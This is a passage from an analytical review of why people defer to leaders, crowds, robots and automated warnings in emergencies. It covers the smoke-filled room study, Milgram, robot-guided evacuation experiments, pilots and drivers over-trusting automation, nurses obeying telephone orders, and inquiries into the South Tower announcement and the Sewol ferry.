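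Based on the published coefficients, teams with directive leaders scored about 14 points higher than teams with participative leaders on familiar fires and about 10 points lower on unfamiliar ones, on a 100-point scale of accuracy. Directive teams were also roughly 80 seconds faster on familiar fires. Their lead of about 27 seconds on unfamiliar fires was not statistically significant.

If the tunnel fire resembles the drills, the crew can reasonably let the supervisor give orders and act on them. If it doesn't, a supervisor who gives orders without asking what is on the cameras may lose accuracy and gain hardly any time. But the supervisor has to decide which kind of fire it is before anyone has had a good look at it. Post and colleagues worry that leaders will tend to mistake an unfamiliar emergency for a familiar one, and so choose the directive style when it does the most harm.

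The participative and directive leaders may have differed less than those labels imply. Trained observers scored the participative leaders only slightly higher on participative behaviour (3.72 against 3.51 on a five-point scale). Team members noticed no difference in participative behaviour, though they did notice that the directive leaders were more directive. The experiment may therefore show the effect of how many orders leaders give, rather than how many questions they ask.

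The results show when obedience would help, a baseline that most experiments on stress and rank lack. All the teams also worked under the same ten-minute limit, so the results do not show whether pressure makes leaders more directive or members more obedient.

### Waiting in a room full of smoke

In the best-known experiment on waiting, the people in danger had no leader. Latané and Darley (1968), in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, asked male students to fill in a questionnaire in a waiting room, then piped smoke in through a wall vent. They ended the experiment after six minutes if nobody had reported the smoke, which by then was thick enough to obscure vision.

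Of 24 students who were alone, 18 (75%) reported the smoke, at least half of them within about two minutes. Ten other students each sat with two accomplices of the experimenters, who glanced at the smoke, shrugged and carried on writing. Only one of those ten reported it. Somebody reported the smoke in only three of the eight groups of three ordinary students.

Students who were alone had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke. If each student in a group of three had acted as they would have alone, at least one would have reported it in 1 − 0.25³ = 98% of groups, but this happened in only 38%. The estimate is rough because there were only eight groups, but chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large.

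The students who were with others took longer to notice the smoke. Only about a quarter of them saw it within five seconds, compared with 63% of those who were alone, perhaps because people avoid looking around a room with strangers in it. But this delayed them only by seconds, and they then sat in visible smoke for minutes, so their failure was not an omission error of the sort Skitka studied.

The students who had stayed put said afterwards that they had decided the smoke was steam, fumes from the air conditioning, or even a gas to make them answer the questionnaire truthfully. They did not say they had recognised a fire and were waiting to be told to leave, so their inaction was not quite waiting for direction either. Pluralistic ignorance explains it better than the volunteer's dilemma does, because each student could see two other people who seemed unworried. A student who believed the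 room was on fire also had a strong reason to get out, whatever the others did.

In a control room, a supervisor might therefore delay a crew just by looking unconcerned. Latané and Darley's accomplices were strangers of no special rank, so their experiment doesn't show whether a superior's calm has more effect than an equal's.

In most experiments, the presence of other people has a smaller effect than it did in the smoke experiment, which was an extreme case. In *The Bystander-Effect*, Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) combined 105 effect sizes from more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations. If half of all lone bystanders would help, an effect of that size would lower each person's chance of helping to about 36%. With two such people acting independently, the victim would still have a 59% chance of being helped.

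The effect was also weaker in dangerous emergencies than in harmless ones, when the attacker was present, and when stepping in carried a physical risk. Fischer and colleagues explain this partly by arguing that people recognise a dangerous emergency sooner and find it more alarming, so they have less need to check how others are reacting. Other bystanders can also help restrain an attacker. In line with this, ordinary participants inhibited people less than accomplices told to do nothing did.

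This is evidence against the simple claim that people wait longer for each other in worse emergencies. But a dangerous emergency isn't necessarily fast-moving or clear. The smoke experiment looked dangerous, and people still sat through it because they didn't know what the smoke was. Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis also concern helping a victim. An operator who can see burning cars knows the fire is real, and the main uncertainty left is which way to run the fans.

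### Orders from people and robots

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, described in his *Obedience to Authority* (1974), tested whether people follow an authority against their own judgement. An experimenter told volunteers to give another man increasingly strong electric shocks whenever the man made a mistake in a memory test. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. In one standard version, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the highest voltage.

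Obedience depended heavily on how the experiment was set up. When the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone, only 9 of 40 volunteers went to the end. Some of the others gave weaker shocks than ordered but told him they were obeying. When two fellow "teachers", also actors, refused to go on, 4 of 40 went to the end. When two experimenters gave opposite orders, nobody went to the end.

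A supervisor on the telephone may therefore have less influence over an operator than one standing in the control room, and one colleague who objects may make it easier for others to object. But Milgram's volunteers were under no time pressure, and they faced a moral conflict more than a factual one, because they could hear that the man was in pain. An operator who doubts the supervisor's instruction about the fans doesn't know who is right, and can defer without going against their conscience.

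Psychologists still disagree about why the volunteers obeyed. Milgram thought that people enter a state in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes. Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, repeated the procedure up to 150 volts and found that 70% of volunteers were ready to continue past that point, not far below the 82.5% in Milgram's version. Burger, Girgis and Manning (2011) then examined how those volunteers responded to the experimenter's scripted prompts. Only the last prompt, which told volunteers that they had no choice, was plainly an order, and everyone who heard it refused. Volunteers heard it only if they had already resisted the earlier prompts, so the refusals don't prove that orders are useless, but they do cast doubt on the idea that people obey orders automatically.

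In *Nothing by Mere Authority*, Haslam, Reicher and Birney (2014) argue that the volunteers went on because they identified with the scientific purpose of the research. In their version of the task, people had to apply unpleasant labels to increasingly pleasant groups, and appeals to science kept them going better than orders did. Others doubt that the deception worked. In *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2020) reanalysed an unpublished survey of Milgram's volunteers and found that those who believed the man was really in pain were more likely to have refused. So some of the apparent obedience may have come from people who suspected that nobody was getting hurt.

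A few experiments have replaced the person in charge with a robot to compare human and machine authority directly. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Cormier, Newman and colleagues asked 27 people to do the very tedious job of renaming computer files by hand for up to 80 minutes. Participants could stop whenever they liked, but whoever was in charge urged them to continue. With a human in charge, 86% (12 of 14) kept going to the end, compared with 46% (6 of 13) with a small humanoid robot. Because the groups were so small, a repeat of the experiment could easily find a much smaller gap.

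Later results suggest a smaller gap between obedience to humans and to robots. In *Comparing Obedience and Efficiency in Tedious Task Performance*, Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025) again used file renaming and found that 75% obeyed the human and 63% the robot. People also worked more slowly for the robot. Evidently, people can follow a machine's orders but put less effort into them, which can't be detected by recording only whether they quit. In *Obedience to Robot* (2023), Grzyb, Maj and Doliński used a shortened form of Milgram's procedure, and 90% of participants pressed every switch, whether the orders came from a robot or a human.

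In these experiments the robot had at most as much authority as a person, and sometimes less. This differs from the experiment with Greek teachers, who accepted harsh marks more readily from an AI than from a colleague. A machine may well be more convincing when it gives information than when it gives orders. The teachers were taking advice about what was true, while the people renaming files already knew the job was pointless and only had to decide whether to continue.

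Participants who kept going at the robot's urging may also have done so to oblige the researchers. The robots were in university laboratories, and participants knew that human researchers had put them there and wanted the data. Similarly, an operator who obeys a fire panel may be deferring to the engineers who installed it. To test whether people defer to the robot itself or to its owners, an experimenter could have the robot give an order that its owners had plainly not foreseen.

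## Staged emergencies and simulators

In staged fires, most people follow a robot guide, often after watching it make mistakes. Pilots, nurses and trainee doctors have also gone along with wrong warnings and wrong orders, in proportions ranging from about one in ten to nearly all. Few of these studies compare an emergency with a calm situation, so they are better evidence of how often people defer or wait than of whether urgency makes them do it.

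### A robot guide in a smoky corridor

For *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette, Alan Wagner and colleagues at Georgia Tech staged a fire in a university building. According to *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a release from the university's research institute (GTRI), they recruited 42 volunteers, mostly students, without telling them what the experiment was about. Each volunteer followed a robot to a conference room to fill in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher steered the robot, which had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side.

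The main experiment had 26 participants. The robot took 13 of them straight to the room. It led the other 13 by a roundabout route, going into the wrong room and circling twice. While the participants were reading with the door closed, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. Participants who opened the door saw the smoke and the robot, now brightly lit, with its arms pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. They had come in through a different doorway with exit signs. All 26 went where the robot directed them.

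The researchers were surprised because they had expected people to abandon a robot that had just got lost. But only 13 people had seen it get lost. If one person in ten would refuse to follow such a robot, there would still be about a 25% chance that all 13 would follow it. If one in four would refuse, the chance would be only about 2%. The experiment therefore shows that most people in this setting would follow the robot, but not that everyone would.

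The researchers then tried harder to discourage people from following the robot. R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) quotes Robinette's overall tally, in which 37 of the 42 volunteers followed the robot, two waited with it and three left by the marked exit. Computerworld reported that all five people in one follow-up group saw the robot break down and still followed it. Gizmodo described what happened to the six people whom the robot directed to a dark room. Subtracting the other groups' results from the tally gives the result for the remaining five, whose robot was immobilised.

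| Group | People | Followed | Stayed with the robot | Left by the marked exit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot had navigated well | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot had taken a roundabout route | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot had broken down | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot was immobilised | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Robot pointed to a dark room | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A researcher had told people in the breakdown group that the robot was broken, and they followed it a few minutes later anyway.

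### Whether following the robot was a mistake

Following the robot may have been sensible for most of the volunteers. The back exit was a real exit. Smoke in the corridor they had come through, and an emergency robot pointing another way, gave them some reason to think the familiar route was dangerous. The robot's earlier mistakes showed that it was bad at finding a conference room, but they were weaker evidence about whether it could locate the fire.

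The dark room is a better test of harmful deference because furniture partly blocked the doorway and no exit was visible. Two people squeezed past a couch and went in. Two stood beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, although they had walked in through a usable exit minutes before. Those two are the experiment's clearest case of waiting, since they neither obeyed the robot nor used the exit they knew. The other two left by that exit. Four of the six therefore did not leave by the exit they knew, but with so few people the true proportion could be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly all. All six said afterwards that they would not trust the robot again.

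Most participants said they followed the robot because it knew more than they did, or because nobody would or could have programmed it to lead people astray. The second reason shows trust in the robot's makers. This answer suggests that people may treat a robot's odd behaviour as part of a plan they don't know about, which would explain why seeing the robot circle a room did so little to discourage them.

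The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations that the researchers raised. The participants may have known they were in no real danger, or they may have followed the robot to be polite or to complete the experiment. Young students may also trust technology more than other people do.

Doubts about the fire are a serious problem for the experiment. Wagner's slides on this research, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, report that participants gave the emergency low scores for realism, although their ratings of confusion changed noticeably. Participants concentrated on the robot, and few noticed the exit sign. A person who thinks the fire is fake risks nothing by following the robot, and may be curious to see where it goes.

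GTRI's release suggests that the robot became an authority figure that people trusted more under the time pressure of an emergency. The experiment could not test this because every participant experienced the alarm and smoke. It also had no human guide for comparison. All 26 people might also have followed a research assistant in a fluorescent jacket who pointed to the same back exit, in which case the result would have little to do with robots.

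Wagner also describes a field study by Serena Booth and colleagues that avoids one of these objections. Its participants did not know they were in an experiment, so they could not have been acting out of a wish to help the researchers. A robot asked students to let it through the secure door of their dormitory, shortly after they had received a security warning. About 80% opened the door when the robot had an excuse for going in. Fifteen people later said they had considered whether it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them had let it in anyway. Politeness could still explain much of this behavior.

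### Robots that fail online

People in online experiments are much less forgiving of a robot that has failed. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes two experiments, with 106 and 129 participants, in which people had to find their way out of virtual mazes. One experiment offered a bonus for a quick exit, and in the other participants had to get out within a time limit to "survive". Before each of two mazes, participants chose whether to use a guide robot. The share who reported trusting the robot fell by 53% when it performed badly, and those who reported trusting it were far more likely to use it.

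At least three differences between the experiments could account for the result. One is the smoke and alarm, which GTRI's release implies made the difference. Another is that the online participants chose at leisure before entering each maze, while people at Georgia Tech chose with the robot standing in front of them. The third is that the online participants had seen the robot fail at exactly the job they needed it for, but at Georgia Tech it had failed at a different job.

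The pilot studies for the mazes also show that people don't always recognise a failure. Robinette and colleagues tried a robot that searched everywhere except where the exit was, then started again. Some participants followed it for more than 15 minutes. Others watched a robot repeatedly run into a wall near the exit without understanding that it was stuck. The researchers dropped both versions because the experiment took too long or the failure was unclear. A person who follows a failing machine may therefore have missed the failure rather than decided to trust the machine despite it.

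A well-timed apology can restore much of the trust a robot loses by making a mistake. In further online experiments that Wagner summarises, the robot apologised or promised to do better either straight after its mistake or when the emergency began. In one comparison, 23% of people trusted it after the early message and 70% after the late one. An apology contains no new information about exits, so people who followed the robot because of it were no better off than those who had ignored it.

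### Following the robot or the crowd

Nayyar and Wagner, in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, ran a larger online experiment with 480 people, 60 in each of eight conditions. A robot guided participants to a virtual meeting room, in some conditions after making a figure of eight around an office. An emergency then began with a 40-second countdown. In some conditions, a robot led the way to an exit on the right. In others, three robots stood at junctions and pointed the way. Half the participants also saw a crowd running to the left. From where participants stood, both exits were out of sight and equally far away.

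| Guidance | Followed a robot with no earlier mistake | Followed a robot that had made a mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robot leads the way, no crowd | 75% | 60% |
| Robot leads the way, crowd goes left | 45% | 12% |
| Robots stand and point, no crowd | 27% | 19% |
| Robots stand and point, crowd goes left | 2% | 3% |

In every condition, fewer people followed the robot when there was a crowd. The robot's earlier mistake made the most difference when people could follow the crowd instead, cutting the share who followed a leading robot from 45% to 12%. Without a crowd, the share fell from 75% to 60%, which could be due to chance in groups of this size. The Georgia Tech volunteers were alone, so they may have followed a robot that had got lost partly because there was nobody else to follow.

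Following the crowd is also deference, and it isn't obviously wiser than following a machine. The people in the crowd may know something, or they may all be copying whoever ran first. In another simulation, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) found that people were more willing to follow a robot against the crowd when the robot explained its directions (*Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*).

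### An unannounced alarm

Wagner's group later returned to a real building for the experiment described in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2023). A robot met each participant near the entrance and led them to a cubicle to read and comment on an article. A smoke alarm then sounded without warning, and participants could follow the robot to an unfamiliar exit or leave the way they had come in. Some took part alone and others in groups. As in the simulation, either one robot led them or several robots stood along the route and directed them.

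*Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) reports that 95.28% of participants followed the robots' guidance. The study had 112 participants, but no whole number out of 112 gives that percentage. It matches 101 out of 106, so the figure probably leaves out a few people. The sample is still much larger than Georgia Tech's, and the result supports the main finding that people alone with a robot will usually go where it directs them, even to a less familiar door.

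It also casts doubt on the online simulations. Robots that stood and pointed persuaded only 27% of people online, even with no crowd and no earlier mistake. If they had done as badly in the building, the overall figure could not have been close to 95%. Perhaps a physical robot is more convincing than an animated one, or perhaps people are more obliging when they have come to a laboratory to take part in robot research. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes the results of earlier attempts to confirm simulations with physical experiments as "mixed". It also cites an evacuation experiment by another laboratory, led by Boukas, in which a robot persuaded only about 12% of evacuees to follow it.

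Wagner warns that evacuees may wait for a robot, or some sign of one, before they start to leave. This would be a serious drawback in a real fire, especially if the robot had broken down. Nayyar, Paik and colleagues measured how long people waited before evacuating and found no difference between conditions, though people guided by several robots got out faster overall. But the study compared one kind of robot guidance with another, so it cannot show whether people would have left sooner with no robot to wait for.

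Making people believe in the emergency remains difficult. Participants know they are in an experiment. Word of a fake fire also spreads quickly on a campus, so Wagner recommends finishing such a study within a few days. A more frightening fire might be more convincing, but someone could panic and get hurt. Wagner's group has turned to virtual reality as a compromise, aiming in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) to immerse people enough to get genuine reactions without putting them in danger.

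### A false fire warning in the cockpit

Airline pilots in a simulator also know that they can't die, but they train in simulators and have professional reasons to take them seriously. Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Mark Burdick put 25 pilots of highly automated airliners through simulated flights, and the pilots missed roughly half of the failures that the automation did not announce. The flights also included a false warning of an engine fire.

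The warning appeared as a message on the cockpit display, but no other instrument showed signs of a fire. Almost every pilot who responded to the message shut down the engine. In interviews afterwards, about two-thirds of them remembered at least one other sign of fire that had not been there.

These false memories make the error hard to classify. The pilots may have glanced at the instruments and "saw" the sign that the warning had led them to expect. In that case they did look for other evidence, and a prompt to check might not have helped. Or they may have seen nothing of the kind in flight and formed the false memory later, when somebody asked them to justify shutting down a healthy engine. Stopping the simulation immediately after the shutdown and asking the pilots what each instrument had shown would help to separate these explanations.

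Shutting down the engine may also have been less foolish than it looks. An airliner can fly on one engine, but a fire can destroy the aircraft, so a pilot might reasonably shut an engine down even if the chance of fire was fairly small. The false memories are stronger evidence of a problem than the shutdowns, because a pilot who knowingly chose the safer option would not have needed to remember extra signs of fire.

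In the same flights, pilots who felt more accountable checked more, but pilots who had been assigned accountability did not. Mosier and colleagues found the link with felt accountability in a post hoc analysis, and pilots who knew they had checked carefully may have been more willing to describe themselves as accountable. Telling pilots to feel responsible may therefore achieve nothing, although assigning accountability reduced errors in later experiments with students.

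### Drivers who watched the obstacle approach

In three test-track experiments reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) found that drivers can see a danger, have the means to avoid it, and still wait for the machine to act. The 106 participants drove a car that steered and braked for itself very reliably but needed supervision. After about 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a rubbish bag that the automation did not avoid.

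Of 76 drivers in the relevant conditions, 21 (28%) crashed while looking at the obstacle. The researchers had explained the system's limits and told drivers they were responsible for supervising it. Reminders during the drive kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but didn't prevent these crashes.

Ordinary inattention does not easily explain this, since the drivers were looking straight at the obstacle. Victor and colleagues conclude that drivers also have to understand that they need to act. After half an hour of faultless driving, they expected the car to deal with whatever came up. They waited for it to act, although it had neither told them to do nothing nor asked them to take over.

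Being on a test track may have encouraged the drivers not to brake. They could reasonably assume that researchers would not let them hit a real car at speed, and some may not have thought a rubbish bag worth avoiding. On a public road they would have more reason to brake. But they would also have spent months, rather than half an hour, with a car that nearly always braked for them, which might make them more likely to rely on it.

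For a tunnel operator, the equivalent is a panel that normally starts the fans itself. The operator correctly locates the smoke and sees that the fans aren't running, but keeps watching because the panel has always started them before. A larger screen would not help, because the operator has already seen the smoke.

### A captain who stops flying

Harper, Kidera and Cullen (1971) simulated pilot incapacitation at an airline to test whether first officers would take over from a captain. Captains pretended to become subtly incapacitated at a set point on the final approach, in poor weather and visibility. In about a quarter of the flights, the aircraft "hit the ground" because the first officer did not take control.

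Rank probably contributed to this result, which people often cite as proof that juniors will let a senior kill them rather than interfere. Taking the controls from a captain is a serious step, and a first officer who did so wrongly would have to justify it. But a subtly incapacitated captain is also hard to recognise, because he sits looking at the instruments much like a captain who is concentrating. A first officer has to notice that the aircraft is off course, realise that the captain isn't correcting it, and then act, all within the last part of an approach. Failing at any of these steps leads to the same crash.

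Harper and colleagues did not isolate the effect of rank. To do that, they would have needed first officers to fly with an incapacitated equal, or captains to fly with an incapacitated first officer at the controls. Such a comparison might not have shown an effect of rank, since more than a quarter of the drivers in Victor's study failed to take over from a car, which has no seniority. People watching somebody or something else steer may be slow to intervene whatever its status, because until then leaving it alone has been the right thing to do.

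The first officers knew they were in a simulator, where instructors often arrange for things to go wrong. This should have made them more suspicious than on a routine flight, so the rate on a real approach could have been higher. But fear of an actual crash might have made them act sooner.

### Medication orders by telephone

The psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues avoided the problem of belief by running their experiment on real hospital wards without telling the nurses. In *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships* (1966), a man the nurse had never met telephoned, said he was a doctor, and told her to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten. He said he would arrive shortly and sign the order then. The label on the bottle listed a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams. Astroten was a harmless placebo, and an observer stopped the nurse before she reached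 the patient.

Of 22 nurses, 21 set out to give the drug. The order broke the hospital's rules because it came by telephone and the drug was not on the ward's authorised list. Evidence against giving the drug was also printed on the bottle. When the researchers described the situation to 33 other nurses and nursing students, 31 said they would not have given the drug, so people are evidently poor at predicting their own obedience.

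In *Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders* (1977), Rank and Jacobson changed the conditions and got nearly the opposite result. The caller used the name of a doctor on the hospital's staff and ordered an obviously excessive dose of Valium, a drug the nurses knew. The nurses were free to talk to each other, and only two of 18 were prepared to give the overdose.

The difference between 21 out of 22 and two out of 18 is far too large to be chance, but several things changed at once, and 11 years had passed. Knowing the drug probably mattered. A nurse who has given Valium many times can tell that a dose is wrong without relying on a label, and has less reason to suppose that the doctor knows something she doesn't. In laboratory studies, experienced radiologists likewise resist wrong advice better than inexperienced ones. Talking to a colleague may also have helped, as the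 presence of a dissenter did in Milgram's experiments.

Both studies concern an overdose rather than a fast-moving emergency. Hofling's caller created some hurry by saying he wanted the drug to take effect before he arrived, but the nurses could have called him back or asked a supervisor. A tunnel operator may not have the minutes it takes to consult someone. If consultation protected Rank and Jacobson's nurses, that protection would be weakest in a real emergency, though they would still be familiar with the drug.

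### Trainee anaesthetists and their consultants

More recent simulations have put juniors beside a senior in a medical crisis. Sydor and colleagues (2013), in *Challenging Authority During a Life-Threatening Crisis*, randomly assigned 49 trainee anaesthetists to a hierarchical or non-hierarchical operating team. The patient was a Jehovah's Witness who had refused blood, and the consultant wanted to give a transfusion anyway. The trainee had several chances to object.

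About 60% of trainees in both kinds of team gave the blood, and independent raters found no difference in how well the two groups challenged the consultant. Trainees later in their training challenged the consultant better. With only about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a 20-percentage-point difference in the share who gave the blood. A few minutes in a friendlier team may also not be enough to undo years of working under consultants.

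The high rate of giving blood isn't clear evidence of deference either. A trainee who thinks a bleeding patient will die without blood may agree with the consultant, or may find it hard to let somebody die over a religious objection, even though the patient has a right to refuse. Asking the trainees for their views before the consultant spoke would have shown how many gave way against their own judgement.

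A clear clinical mistake tests deference more cleanly than an ethical dilemma does. In *Power and Conflict*, Friedman and colleagues (2015) simulated an emergency in which the patient's airway was failing and the consultant made clearly incorrect decisions, and they varied how the consultant treated the trainee. Objecting in this scenario meant trying to save the patient, so an ethical dilemma could not explain a trainee's silence.

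A senior's manner can make a large difference to whether juniors speak up, at least outside a crisis. In *Influence of Surgeon Behavior on Trainee Willingness to Speak Up* (Salazar and colleagues, 2014), 55 medical students assisted at a simulated operation with a surgeon who either encouraged or discouraged them. When the surgeon later made a mistake, 82% of the encouraged students spoke up, compared with 30% of the discouraged students. Medical students rank further below a surgeon than trainee anaesthetists do below a consultant, so they may depend more on encouragement. They also had little to lose, since the patient was a simulator and they might never work with that surgeon again. A trainee on a real ward may depend on the senior for a reference.

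## What accident and disaster investigations found

Accident investigators study people who had no reason to think they were in an experiment. Official inquiries have described people obeying wrong instructions, waiting for instructions that never came, and overriding guidance that was right. These inquiries can't show how common each behavior is, because they mostly follow emergencies that went badly.

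| Event | Guidance people had | Time they had | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 37 US airline accidents, 1978–1990 | Mostly a captain's decisions | Often seconds or minutes | In 31 accidents, a crew member failed to notice or challenge a colleague's error |
| World Trade Center, South Tower, 2001 | An announcement to stay or return, and contrary advice from other sources | 16 minutes | Most left, but some stayed or turned back |
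| Sewol ferry, 2014 | Repeated announcements to stay put | About an hour | Many passengers stayed in their cabins |
| Uvalde school shooting, 2022 | No clear command | 77 minutes | Officers waited in a corridor |
| Patriot missile batteries, 2003 | A wrong automated classification | Very little | Operators accepted it and fired |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | A correct machine identification | Minutes | The crew rejected it and fired |

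### Errors that first officers did not challenge

In *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) re-examined 37 accidents that it had blamed at least partly on the crew. It identified 302 errors, of which 70 were failures to monitor or challenge someone else's error. These failures occurred in 31 of the accidents. In 19 accidents, one came after the last error that the NTSB considered a cause, when speaking up may have been the crew's last chance to prevent the accident. In one accident, a captain kept the aircraft in a holding pattern without working out how long the fuel would last, and neither the first officer nor the flight engineer voiced concern in time.

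The 70 failures may not all reflect deference to rank. The NTSB could not tell whether a crew member had noticed an error and kept quiet or had never noticed it, because cockpit recorders don't capture what pilots saw. Dismukes studied incidents that pilots had reported themselves and describes 35 in which the monitoring pilot was too busy with other duties to catch a colleague's error in time. In 13 of them, the pilot was looking down, usually at paperwork or the flight computer. Pilots may find it easier to admit to being busy than to being timid, but these reports fit the limited-attention theory at least as well as an authority gradient.

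The kinds of error that went unchallenged are better evidence that rank matters. The NTSB recorded a missing challenge for 28 of 51 tactical decision errors (55%), such as continuing a bad approach, but for only 11 of 73 procedural errors (15%), such as skipping a checklist. Of the 28 unchallenged decisions, 20 were failures to act. *Safety Recommendation* (1994), the NTSB's letter to the aviation regulator, suggests that these are hard to challenge because a first officer has to decide both that the captain is wrong and when to say so, and may worry that the captain will hear it as a challenge to their authority. If the captain should abandon an approach but flies on, there may be no obvious moment to speak, so the first officer waits, hoping the captain is about to act. The drivers in Victor's test-track experiments similarly waited for their car to brake, though rank was not involved.

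The NTSB's totals also allow a rough comparison by rank. First officers made 54 of the failures to monitor or challenge, and captains made 10. Captains made 158 errors of other kinds, and first officers made 65. First officers therefore had about one recorded failure for every three errors by captains, while captains had only one for every six or seven errors by first officers. An authority gradient would produce this difference. But captains also made 49 of the 51 tactical decision errors, which may be hard for anyone to challenge, and the two by first officers are far too few to compare the ranks on this type of error.

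Sometimes the captain deferred to the first officer. At Detroit in 1990, a DC-9 taxied in poor visibility onto an active runway, where a Boeing 727 taking off hit it. The first officer had falsely told the captain that he knew the airport, and had also lied about his military record. The captain followed his directions onto the wrong taxiways without checking their position himself. The NTSB described "a virtual reversal of roles", and also blamed poor signs, markings and lighting. Listening more to subordinates is therefore not always safer than keeping decisions with the leader, since a subordinate can be confident and wrong.

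GAO's *Human Factors*, a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes a 1994 crash at Charlotte that killed 37 people. Just before the crash, the wind suddenly changed direction and the captain gave an incorrect order, which the first officer did not question. The GAO looked at 169 major-airline accidents from 1983 to 1995. Pilots' performance helped cause about 30% of them, and in at least a third of those the pilots had not applied the principles of crew resource management correctly. Those cases, about one in ten of all the accidents, include other failures of teamwork besides unquestioned orders.

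Haste may have contributed to the accidents in the NTSB's review. Of the 31 flights with known schedules, 55% were running late, compared with 17% to 35% in a sample of ordinary flights. If that sample was typical, the odds of such an accident were roughly two to six times as high for late flights as for on-time ones. Bad weather could explain some of this, because it delays flights and makes them more dangerous. The NTSB also found no link between lateness and the number or type of errors a crew made, so these figures don't show that hurried first officers were more likely to stay silent.

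### The announcement in the South Tower

On 11 September 2001, a hijacked plane hit the North Tower of the World Trade Center at 8:46, about 16 minutes before another plane hit the South Tower. According to the 9/11 Commission, the official US inquiry, the South Tower's deputy fire safety director said at 8:49 that he would not order an evacuation until he heard from a fire department boss "or somebody". At about that time, an announcement told people in the South Tower that the incident was in the other tower, that their own building was safe, and that they should stay on or return to their floors.

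The announcement followed the written procedure in telling people where the incident was, but not in telling them to stay or return. The Commission knew of no instruction to the deputy director that would explain this. He probably made the announcement himself, but he died when the tower collapsed. American RadioWorks' *The Response on the Ground* quotes Brian Clark, a survivor, who remembered hearing that there was "no need to evacuate" and that people already leaving could take the lifts back to their offices.

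By 8:57, fire chiefs in the North Tower had asked building staff and a police officer to evacuate the South Tower, but the Commission could not establish whether that order reached the deputy director. At 9:00, the commander of the Port Authority police, the complex's own force, ordered everyone out of all the buildings, but over a radio channel the deputy director could not hear. Shortly before the impact, another announcement said people could begin an orderly evacuation if conditions warranted it. The deputy director may therefore have spent several minutes waiting for an order the chiefs had already given.

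People who asked somebody else could get the opposite advice. NIST, the US government's standards institute, published transcripts of calls to the Port Authority's police desk. At 8:49, the desk told a caller from the bank Morgan Stanley that everybody should get out. Four minutes later, it gave the same advice to a caller on the 95th floor, but it told some other callers to stand by. Morgan Stanley's own security officials decided to evacuate the more than 20 floors the bank occupied.

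Some people turned back after reaching the ground. Security officials, who were not part of the fire safety staff, sent a group of 20 back upstairs from the lobby. Stanley Praimnath, who worked for another bank, told a guard that he was going home because he had seen fireballs. American RadioWorks reports that the guard told him the building was safe, and Praimnath went back to his office. He deferred to the guard, but he had only weak evidence that his own tower was in danger, because the fireballs came from the other one.

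NIST estimates that about three-quarters of the people above the 78th floor, the lowest floor the second plane damaged, got below the impact zone before the plane hit. Most survivors told NIST's interviewers that they had started to leave by then. About 630 people died in the South Tower, and only 11 had started below the 78th floor. The announcement therefore mostly harmed people who stayed on the upper floors, went back up to them, or were still waiting for a lift in the 78th-floor lobby.

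How much harm the announcement did depends partly on when it was made, which the Commission puts at about 8:49 and NIST at about 9:00. At 8:49, it could have kept people at their desks for most of the 16 minutes. By 9:00 many had already left, so it would mainly have stopped or turned back those still leaving.

In the North Tower, damaged equipment kept many people from hearing announcements, and most of those who could leave did so without waiting for any. They had much stronger warning than people in the South Tower, since many had felt the building move or seen smoke. Even so, their behaviour is evidence against the idea that people in danger usually wait for instructions. Some stayed because emergency telephone operators told them to, following the standard advice for fires in tall buildings. The operators did not know that the fire chiefs had decided to evacuate everyone.

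### Passengers told to stay aboard the Sewol

The South Korean ferry Sewol capsized on 16 April 2014 with 476 people aboard. The 304 who died included 250 high school students from the same year. After the ship began to lean, the captain had the crew tell passengers to stay where they were. According to Monash University's *4.16 The Sewol Ferry Disaster*, nobody withdrew the instruction even when the captain and crew abandoned ship 50 minutes later. Passengers could have taken to the lifeboats for about an hour, but many died in their cabins waiting to be told what to do.

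Staying put may have been sensible for the first few minutes, because people can fall when they walk about on a tilting ship. It became more dangerous as the ship took on water. The passengers could feel the ship leaning, but they had to judge for themselves when the announcement was no longer good advice. They were obeying a wrong instruction while waiting for a new one. Someone who has decided to trust the crew may have no obvious point at which to stop, particularly if they don't know that the crew has left.

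Rescuers were also misinformed. According to court evidence described in Baird Maritime's *South Korean investigators cite stability and steering issues in Sewol ferry tragedy*, the Sewol's captain falsely radioed that he had ordered an evacuation. South Korean courts later acquitted former coast guard officials of professional negligence. Daum's *Supreme Court upholds acquittals of Coast Guard officials for Sewol response* reports that the Seoul High Court thought the officials would have had difficulty predicting that passengers close to drowning would stay inside. If the court was right, an emergency plan that relies on people to save themselves once the danger is obvious may fail in the same way.

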